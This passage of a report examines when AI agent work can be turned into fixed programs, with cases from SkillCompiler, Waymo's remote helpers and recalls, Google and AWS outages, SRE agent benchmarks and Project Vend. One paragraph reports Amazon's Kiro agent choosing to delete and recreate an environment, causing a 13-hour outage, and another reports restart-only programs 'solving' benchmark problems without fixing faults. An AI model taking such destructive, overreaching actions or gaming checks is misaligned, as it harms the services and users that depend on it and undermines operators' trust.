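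*Auto* tested new inputs with a stream of 300 support tickets in which new categories appeared at three points. A guard compared each ticket's wording with earlier tickets and decided whether the compiled program should answer. With a loose guard, the program answered 272 tickets, and 48.9% of its answers did not match the intended categories. It filed 32 security problems as software bugs. No error appeared, so the system seemed to be working well at low cost. A stricter guard reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.4% but sent more tickets to a costly general model.

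The original agent, as well as the guard, caused errors. In a third arrangement, the agent handled unfamiliar tickets and its answers went into later versions of the program. Total cost fell to less than a sixth of the agent's estimated cost, and the program agreed with the agent on 96.9% of tickets seen before. Yet 53.8% of the program's answers differed from the intended categories, because the agent worked with only three of the six. A compiler that checks a program against an agent can preserve the agent's mistakes, so someone has to catch them by comparing the answers with what the company wanted.

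### Compiling part of a job

Many designs therefore compile some operations and leave the others to an agent. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillCompiler, a system that makes this choice separately for each operation. It writes a program only if the operation has explicit inputs and outputs, a clear procedure, conditions that the system can observe beforehand and a result that it can check afterwards. The available tools must also allow the operation to finish in a limited number of steps. The agent handles any operation that fails one of these requirements or for which no program passes its tests. The system stores working programs for use in other tasks.

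SkillCompiler's benefit varied with the kind of work. On LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 11 to 32 percentage points above the best competing method, depending on the model. On SearchQA, where agents answer general questions from search results, the gain was only one or two points. Yang and colleagues suggest that selective compilation helps most where the same well-defined operations recur, and least where the work is mainly interpreting context.

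In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands, Yang and colleagues' agent with stored skills completed 98.3% of tasks, compared with 79.6% for an agent without them. Programs carried out 87% of the actions, but calls to the model fell only from 20 to 15 per task. Programs took over much of the routine work, but many decisions still required the model. When Yang and colleagues switched off the component that writes programs, success dropped to 53.5%, below that of the agent without stored skills. The drop therefore seems to reflect damage to a system built around programs, and to overstate what programs add to an ordinary agent.

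Irreversible actions need a stricter rule. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compiled a recurring request to collect money through a payment app, reducing 34 recorded operations to 11. The program passed 15 of 21 tests on cases left out of compilation. The six failures came from a situation missing from the records, where the program asked for help instead of acting. For another request, involving a music app and a to-do list, the compiler refused to produce a program because the recorded runs left unclear what an irreversible step should do. Refusing requires one more run by the agent, whereas a wrong guess could lose a user money or data.

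### How companies use agents

Companies had reached a similar compromise by 2025. Between April and November of that year, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 systems in use or on trial for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of work in advance. One system that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. A model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment, with strict tests before anything reached the live system.

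In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers said they had given up some capability to gain control and reliability. Most had no quick automatic test of whether the output was right, and 74% relied on people to evaluate it.

These workflows have a fixed order of stages, but a model still interprets each case and an expert often approves the result, so they are not frozen tools in the way that DEC's program was between releases. The sample leaned towards the researchers' contacts and companies willing to talk, and the models dated from 2025. Agents can now complete far longer tasks, so the ten-step figure is a poor guide to current practice. The teams' reasons are probably less outdated, since a company with a more capable model still needs a way to check whether an insurance request was correct.

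Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made a similar change to its agent product, Agentforce. Salesforce explained that agents relying on a language model throughout had no record of which required steps a customer had completed, so they sometimes returned to a finished step. Longer procedures gave them more chances to lose track. A hypothetical agent with a 98% chance of keeping its place at each step would complete 20 steps without losing it only about two-thirds of the time. The version that Salesforce made generally available in February 2026 separates fixed execution from the model's reasoning.

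Two Salesforce executives described the change differently. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said that "all of us" at the company had been more confident in the models a year earlier. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the aim was greater control and not a retreat from language models. Both were describing their own company's product, and neither gave failure rates from before and after the change.

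People also remain involved in some newer systems. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes a system that the banking-software company Zafin uses for software requests. People stepped in an average of 2.9 times per request to steer the work, clarify what they wanted or review the result.

Some programmers write a fixed check and let the agent choose how to do the work. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions that specify when a coding agent should start, what it should achieve, how to test the result and when to stop. In 35 of the loops, the main check was a deterministic test or a written rule, and in 11 it was another model's opinion. This arrangement suits software because a test can run within seconds of each change. The team that automated insurance requests had no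 such test, and learned of some mistakes only when a patient's approval came late or somebody lost money.

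## Driverless cars

Unlike an insurance request, a car halfway across a junction can't wait long for somebody to look at it. It also meets roadworks, floods and traffic police in combinations that no designer could list beforehand. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has nonetheless driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars run software that engineers tested before release. People at operations centres respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and engineers change how the cars drive by issuing a new release.

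### What the car decides and what a helper may advise

Waymo described this division of work in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about their remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies. The onboard software does all the steering and braking, including emergency manoeuvres. In an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote helper. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases, the helper may suggest a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average. The car stays in control while it waits and usually resolves the question itself before the helper replies.

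The car's software also decides whether and when to follow a helper's suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Helpers can't steer the car. A specially trained team in the United States has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by the date of the letter nobody had used it outside training. The same team deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

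Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). That is about one helper for every 43 cars, which can work only if few cars need an answer at the same moment. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, but it told Markey that requests per mile had fallen. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

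### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's engineers compare each candidate release with acceptance criteria, which are targets for the vehicle, its driving and how the service runs. A separate safety case sets out the evidence that a system approved this way is safe enough to drive without a person. In every release cycle, engineers also test that the car still refuses unsafe suggestions from helpers.

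According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. Staff then monitor whether the cars perform as well on the road as predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this step. An approval is therefore a forecast, unlike the proofs about aircraft advisories.

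### The safety record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Its latest figures run to the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

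Waymo counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

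The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive person. Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles to test deaths separately. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped beforehand, according to Quartz (2026). These gaps don't seem large enough to cancel an 82% difference on city streets, but they are a good reason not to assume the same difference on freeways.

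A more serious difficulty for a frozen tool is that the figures pool many releases. Waymo's totals imply about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. At four million miles a week, a release used for eight weeks covers 32 million miles, over which the average rate would produce 0.35 serious crashes. If a new release doubled the risk, the expected number would rise to 0.7, with an even chance of seeing none. Lesser injuries are more informative, because the same doubling would raise the expected number of injury crashes from about 21 to 43. Although the long-run record is strong evidence about how Waymo makes releases, it is weak evidence about any rare danger in the current one.

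### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

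The older feature had not caused this error before, so engineers could have tested it thoroughly in earlier releases without finding anything wrong. The error also concerns the specification, because "don't block a bus" and "don't pass a stopped school bus" are both sensible rules, and somebody has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. The fix gave priority to staying stopped.

| 2025 | Event |
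|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| September 22 | First known case, which Waymo's monitoring picks up |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the federal investigation. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. The last car received the fix eight weeks after the first known case, which is very fast by aviation standards but still about 40 school days.

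Austin's school district complained that five more violations had occurred after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured it that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pickup and drop-off times. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but this can't explain what happened on January 12, 2026.

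The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo car in Austin. The car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

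The case shows how limited a car's ability to reject a remote helper's answer can be. A car can reject a path when it detects a cyclist about to enter it. But this car presumably requested help with the bus because it was uncertain whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that a single remote input can be enough to make someone a driver. Whether or not the helper was legally a driver, their answer decided whether this car moved.

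In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Engineers replaced the faulty rule in eight weeks, but a year later regulators were still investigating whether the replacement was good enough.

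### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) gave its account to California's Public Utilities Commission the following month. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car first sends a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

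Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for help rose far above normal and helpers took longer to reply. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 PM, sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back, and resumed service in most of the city the next day.

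Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Not all stops were at dark traffic lights, because other drivers' behaviour and ordinary congestion also held cars up. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

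Within six weeks, by January 30, Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests from cars about dead traffic lights now alerts its staff, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. The mark gives the cars the reason the lights are dark, so they need to send requests less often.

### When exceptions arrive together

The request for confirmation was a precaution, and on an ordinary day it delays a car by a few seconds. To see why it failed, suppose that 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours on average, which makes an average of 100 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so more than 130 in an hour is rare. If each answer takes a minute, three helpers can answer 180 requests an hour and will seldom keep a car waiting long.

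Now suppose one cause makes every car request help within the same hour. The helpers receive 1,000 requests and answer 180, which leaves 820 cars waiting at the end of the hour. Even if no car sends another request, the last one gets its answer about five and a half hours after the surge began.

When cars need help independently of one another, a bigger fleet is easier to staff. With 10,000 cars, the average is 1,000 requests an hour and the standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the average instead of 10%, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare helpers on ordinary days. That proportion doesn't shrink when many cars need help for the same reason, because the surge grows in step with the number of cars affected. A company that staffs for ordinary days will therefore look more efficient as it grows but be no better prepared for a blackout.

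Conditions in San Francisco were worse than in this example in at least two respects. A car that got past one dark traffic light might soon reach another and request help again. Waiting cars also added to the congestion, which was one of the reasons cars stopped. Human drivers faced the same dark lights, but each decided alone when to go, so they did not queue for somebody else's attention.

However, requests with the same cause often have the same answer. A person who marks a blackout on the map can replace hundreds of separate replies with a single judgment. This works if somebody notices that the requests belong together, which is the purpose of the alert, and if engineers have already built a way to send the answer to every car. Another shared cause may need different preparation. If the mobile network failed, for example, the cars could neither ask for help nor receive the mark. Waymo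 says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, which is safe for one car but may be less safe for several hundred on the same streets.

### Whether the car is an agent

In its recall report, Waymo wrote that the software "reasoned that it should proceed" past the school bus. Based on this wording, one could object that Waymo is an unsuitable example, because a neural network that predicts what a bus driver will do and then chooses whether to move is already exercising judgment. If so, Waymo has put an agent on the road rather than a tool.

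A driverless car is both an agent and frozen, because it reasons about each move using a rule that stays the same until the next software release. But engineers can't inspect the car the way they inspect a table of aircraft advisories, because nobody can read the network's rule or list every situation the car will meet. The evidence that it drives well in general therefore comes from statistics gathered in simulation and on the road.

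Freezing the rule still has practical value. Engineers traced the school-bus error to one release and could repair it in every car. If each car had kept learning from its own journeys, they might have had to find and correct thousands of slightly different behaviours. But with a frozen rule, one mistake reaches the whole fleet at once. The car can also do harm in far fewer ways than an office agent with access to email and a bank account, because it can only steer, brake, pull over or signal for help.

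People change some of what affects the car's driving between releases. They answer the queries it sends, update its maps, mark blackouts and decide where it may go. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers Waymo's May 2026 recall of 3,791 cars that might drive onto flooded roads. While engineers worked on the software, the company updated the maps and narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate. It also restricted freeway driving after the defect described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

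In November, Waymo issued another recall because cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and a second because cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the recalls came days after the state barred the cars from its freeways. A release can drive on city streets for weeks without its designers and have far fewer crashes than people do, as long as helpers are on duty. But the designers have had to revisit how the software handles closed lanes and roadworks on freeways at least twice in six months.

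Waymo can usually deal with a new kind of exception by keeping its cars away from it, and in San Francisco it could suspend the whole service for a night. That remedy is much less useful to engineers who run an online service, because their job is to keep it running.

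## Keeping online services running

A large online service runs on thousands of computers, and some of them fail every day. Operations engineers watch the service, add machines when traffic rises, install new software and repair what breaks, preferably without interrupting users. Google calls this work site reliability engineering. Its engineers have been automating the work for over twenty years and have written frankly about the results.

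### What Google has turned into fixed programs

Google's engineers use the word "toil" for operations work that they think a machine should do. Harvieux (2020) describes toil as manual, repetitive work that produces nothing of lasting value and grows in proportion to the service. One of his examples is handling requests for quota, an allowance of computing resources. According to Google's *Eliminating Toil*, the company limits operations work to half of its reliability engineers' time. That leaves them time for engineering projects, such as writing programs that replace the toil.

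Google's history of its automation describes five steps from manual work to a system that repairs itself. Its example is database failover, in which another copy of the database takes over when the main copy fails.

1. An engineer switches to another copy by hand.
2. An engineer writes a script for the job and keeps it in a personal folder.
3. The engineer adds the database to a general failover script that everyone uses.
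4. The database comes with its own failover script.
5. The database detects the failure and switches over without anyone's help.

The database behind Google's advertising business shows why the last step matters. Failover by hand took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2008 the team began moving the database onto Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines and may move each program once or twice a week. One or two hour-long failovers a week would make the database unavailable for 0.6% to 1.2% of the time, so people could not keep it running much more than 99% of the time. In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider, which completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds. The team's time spent on routine operations fell by 95%.

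Failover suits a frozen tool because the goal is clear, the failure happens often, and the program can check within seconds whether the new copy works. Borg handles broken machines on the same principle. Thousands of machines enter service, fail and are sent for repair every day without work from reliability engineers.

Other automation at Google went out of date quickly, as Lehman would have expected of programs embedded in a changing business. For a time, a central team ran the scripts that prepared new groups of machines for use. The systems were changing more than a thousand times a day, and the team no longer knew each service well enough to notice what the scripts had missed. The process recovered after Google made each service's own team responsible for its automation again.

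A rule can also become dangerous when the meaning of a fact it relies on changes. Google's engineers set up one large storage system to leave the first disk of each machine unused, to make the system faster. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to erase. It immediately erased the entire storage system. Google could recover from the mistake because it had other copies of the data.

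### A restart loop, step by step

The simplest repair program restarts a server that has stopped working. With invented figures, such a program might follow these steps:

1. Every ten seconds, send the server a test request.
2. If three tests in a row fail, stop sending it users' requests and restart it.
3. Wait a minute, then test it again. If it passes, return it to service.
4. If it still fails after three restarts, move its work to another machine and notify an engineer.

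The program waits for three failures in a row because a healthy server may occasionally miss a test. If a healthy server misses one test in a hundred by chance, a program that reacted to every failure would restart it needlessly about 86 times over a day's 8,640 tests. Three misses in a row have a probability of one in a million, so a needless restart would happen only about once every four months. Waiting also means the program takes about 20 seconds longer to notice a real failure.

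This calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the network between the tester and the servers fails, every server misses its tests at once, and the program restarts them all even though none is broken. Waymo's remote helpers had the same problem in the San Francisco power cut. A designer can limit how many servers the program takes out of service at a time, but has to choose that limit before knowing what the next shared failure will be.

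Google built a loop of this kind to prepare new machines. Engineers paired each test of a service's settings with a fix. When a test failed, the program ran the fix and tested again. After several failed attempts, it stopped and notified someone. Every fix was supposed to be safe to repeat, but some were not. Because some tests also failed at random, the program sometimes ran a fix on a working system and left it in an inconsistent state.

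### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that manage DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn names into numerical internet addresses.

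DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, far too many for people to keep up to date. A program called the Planner regularly makes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. Two of these copies collided as follows:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began applying it to DynamoDB's addresses one by one. Unusual delays held it up.
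2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest plans to every address, then started a clean-up process to delete plans that were much older.
4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The main address no longer led to any machine.

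The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the Planner's later plans could not take effect. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, nobody could open a new connection to DynamoDB through its main address in the region. Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause at 12:38 AM, applied temporary repairs by 1:15, and restored all the records by 2:25.

This collision could not have happened with a single Enactor. Amazon had added the others for reliability, and they protected the service against the failure of one copy but also created a new way for it to fail. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the outage. That rule is short and easy to check, but somebody had to realise that the programs needed it.

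### Why the repair did not end the outage

Restoring DynamoDB set off a second failure. AWS assigns each physical server to a manager program under a lease, which the manager must keep renewing. Without a lease, a server cannot accept new virtual machines, the computers that customers rent. The leases had been expiring for more than two hours because the managers needed DynamoDB to renew them. When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The requests timed out before the managers could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

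An invented example shows how such a queue can grow forever. Suppose a manager handles ten requests a second and each request expires after five minutes, so it can handle 3,000 before they expire. If 10,000 arrive together, the other 7,000 expire while they wait, and each is followed by a new request at the back of the queue. Unless something removes the expired requests, the manager works through them first, and the new ones expire before it reaches them.

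AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 AM.

The backlog then delayed the network settings of new virtual machines. Another automatic system tests the machines behind customers' websites and withdraws any that fail, much like the restart loop. It put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed some tests and passed others, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed its tests, and the delays made another program withdraw capacity from whole sites. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off that automatic response, and the healthy machines returned to service. The last of the three main disruptions ended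 that afternoon, more than 14 hours after the first began.

A smaller failure shows how hard it can be for a program to recognise an exception. AWS's customer support centre switched to another region as planned. Its designers had also prepared in case a system holding account details failed to respond, but that system returned invalid data instead, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

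AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could correct them. It also promised a limit on how much capacity the testing system could withdraw, new tests of lease recovery, and better control of queues. These are all new fixed rules. But on the night of the outage, the engineers had to work out which automatic systems to repair, restart, slow down or turn off, and no procedure specified the order.

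### How AI agents perform in tests

If the unfamiliar failures need judgment, AI agents might supply it. The most demanding recent test of repairs is *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which put faults into three working applications and gave each agent an hour to repair them. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic, stay within its permissions and leave protected data intact. Its repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The best configuration, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

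Agents often found the right fix but still failed the task. In 1,638 of 2,967 runs with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the other 672 failed only because the service had not recovered. Some agents stopped while a queue was still emptying, but more often the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent did not clear up. Most of the rest failed a safety check, for example because the agent changed a setting again after correcting it. Giving the models more time to reason helped little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which could be chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

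A fixed rule outside the agent would help with some of these mistakes. For example, a program could keep an incident open until error rates had stayed normal for several minutes. This would catch agents that stopped too early, but it would not help them work out how to remove the damaged records.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how agents handle familiar and unfamiliar failures. They took 34 problems from earlier benchmarks and added 13 with new kinds of failure, including disk errors and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. They ran each problem three times, with and without noise, meaning minor unrelated disturbances. The table shows how often agents both diagnosed and repaired the failure.

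| Agent and model | Older problems | New kinds of failure | Older problems, with noise | New kinds, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 51.0% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% | 45.1% | 10.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 10.3% | 27.5% | 12.8% |

Most agents did far worse on the new kinds of failure, but Claude Code's gap nearly vanished with noise. This suggests that 13 problems are too few for a precise estimate. The new failures may also be harder. In the disk problem, for example, the agents blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar failures is more informative than the scores.

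A frozen tool did surprisingly well in a third test. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about sixty overlapping faults in an hour and scored each method on grouping the alerts, locating the cause and repairing it. One method, a fixed table with no AI, returned a service to its previous version after error alerts, added capacity after certain others, and restarted anything it did not recognise. It came second, with 33.5 out of 100. The winner scored 41.3, using fixed rules to group alerts and calling a language model once per round to diagnose them and plan repairs.

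No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the test removed them. The table reached that figure but left users with 11% more disrupted service than if nobody had acted. The test used cheaper models and removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so it is a poor guide to what the best agents can do at an ordinary pace. It does show that a short table can identify many common faults and still do harm when used to respond to them.

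A restart can also clear an alert without fixing the underlying fault. Clark and colleagues cite an older benchmark, ITBench, in which a program that just kept restarting things could "solve" 8 of 18 problems this way.

### Agents at work in Google and Microsoft

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that Google uses as the first responder to many alerts. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel, drawing on examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and selects a remedy. If the alert does not clear, the agent investigates again. When it cannot find the cause, it passes the case and its notes to an engineer.

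AI Operator can act without approval in minor incidents, but an engineer must approve critical operations. It cannot change Google's systems directly. A separate control system first simulates each requested action, confirms that it relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk looks high, the control system sends the request to a person, even when the agent could normally act alone. Engineers can also halt all the agents' actions at once.

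Google's arrangement is the reverse of the one in *Auto*, where a compiled program handles familiar cases and an agent takes the rest. At Google, the agent does the reasoning, and fixed safety checks limit what it can do. Google has also kept its older automation. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser with the same title, states as a principle that AI need not replace processes that conventional programs already handle well.

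Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they give no overall success rate. They do report that, in a controlled comparison, a more limited tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer on duty shortened the average time to contain an incident by 10%.

Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) gives a bolder figure, reporting that the company's agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents in over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without a person. That is an upper limit from a product announcement, which doesn't describe how difficult the incidents were, and some may have been toil. In AbdulAziz's *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (2026), a Microsoft engineer praises the agent for helping with quota requests, which Harvieux lists as work for ordinary automation.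 AbdulAziz also reports that Microsoft uses specialised agents for well-defined kinds of incident and a general one to adapt to new situations.

Agents can cause failures as well as repair them. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, part of AWS was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the disruption brief and blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Both accounts can be true, because an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted the environment. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document later listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the mention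 of AI before a meeting about the incidents.

### Whether new failures run out

Almost any single incident can be turned into a new fixed rule. AWS is correcting its Enactor, and Google's agents already write new instructions for responders after incidents. Whether such rules could eventually remove the need for judgment in the job as a whole depends on how quickly new causes of failure appear.

Suppose that a system contains N causes of failure that nobody has yet met. Each has a probability λ of surfacing on a given day, and engineers write a perfect rule against it as soon as it does. Meanwhile, changes to the system add b new causes a day. The number of hidden causes settles at the level where as many surface as arrive:

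λN = b.

If changes to a service add b hidden causes of failure a day, then in the long run engineers meet b new kinds of failure a day, however quickly they write rules. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 hidden causes, each surfacing once in 1,000 days, engineers at first meet one new kind of failure a day. That rate halves in about two years if changes add no new causes, but if they add one every two days, it levels off at one new kind of failure every two days.

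The rules may also introduce new causes of failure, as the extra Enactors did. If each new rule brings r new causes on average, and r is less than 1, the long-run rate becomes b/(1 − r), which is a quarter more failures at r = 0.2. Better testing lowers both b and r, and retiring old software removes some causes before they surface.

The available evidence suggests that changes to online services keep causing new failures. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which faulty code and settings caused 39.5% of severe incidents, and deployment errors another 13.2%. These figures do not separate new mistakes from repeated ones. Public reports of large outages do not settle this either. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that an outage in the same AWS region four years earlier also began with DNS errors, but outages that start with the same symptom can have different causes.

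The rate of change is likely to rise. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that organisations using AI to produce software aim to quadruple their code changes. Unless testing improves to match, b will rise too.

However, engineers do not always need a separate rule for each cause. Borg can restart a program whatever made it crash, and returning to the previous version of a service undoes a bad change even if nobody understands it. Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly. General remedies like these probably explain much of why frozen tools handle so many incidents. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes follow one another quickly, going back to an earlier version may also remove an urgent security fix. In the AWS outage, withdrawing machines that failed their tests, another general remedy, made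 matters worse.

So a frozen tool can do most repairs, but the remaining failures need someone who can decide when the usual remedies are wrong. Google's two accounts differ on how to keep such people. The older history recommends regular drills to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and want engineers to design safeguards instead. The engineers who restored AWS's leases had no procedure and had to rely on their knowledge of how the system behaved. If agents take over the ordinary incidents that teach people this, the agents will need to handle unfamiliar incidents dependably before the last experienced engineers retire.

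## Running a small shop

A shopkeeper's goal is less clearly defined than that of an engineer repairing a database, who knows what a working database looks like. Aiming to make a profit does not determine what to sell, whom to trust or when to give a refund, and a bad decision may take weeks to show. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that gives AI agents businesses to run and studies what goes wrong, have tested agents on the whole job. They began with an office fridge, and Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café that employ people.

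### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in spring 2025 in which an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesalers. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance and looked them up later.

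Claudius handled ordinary buying fairly well. It ordered more when stock ran low, and it quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody wanted. Its pricing was much worse. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It sold many at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the business's value. The business lost money overall. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

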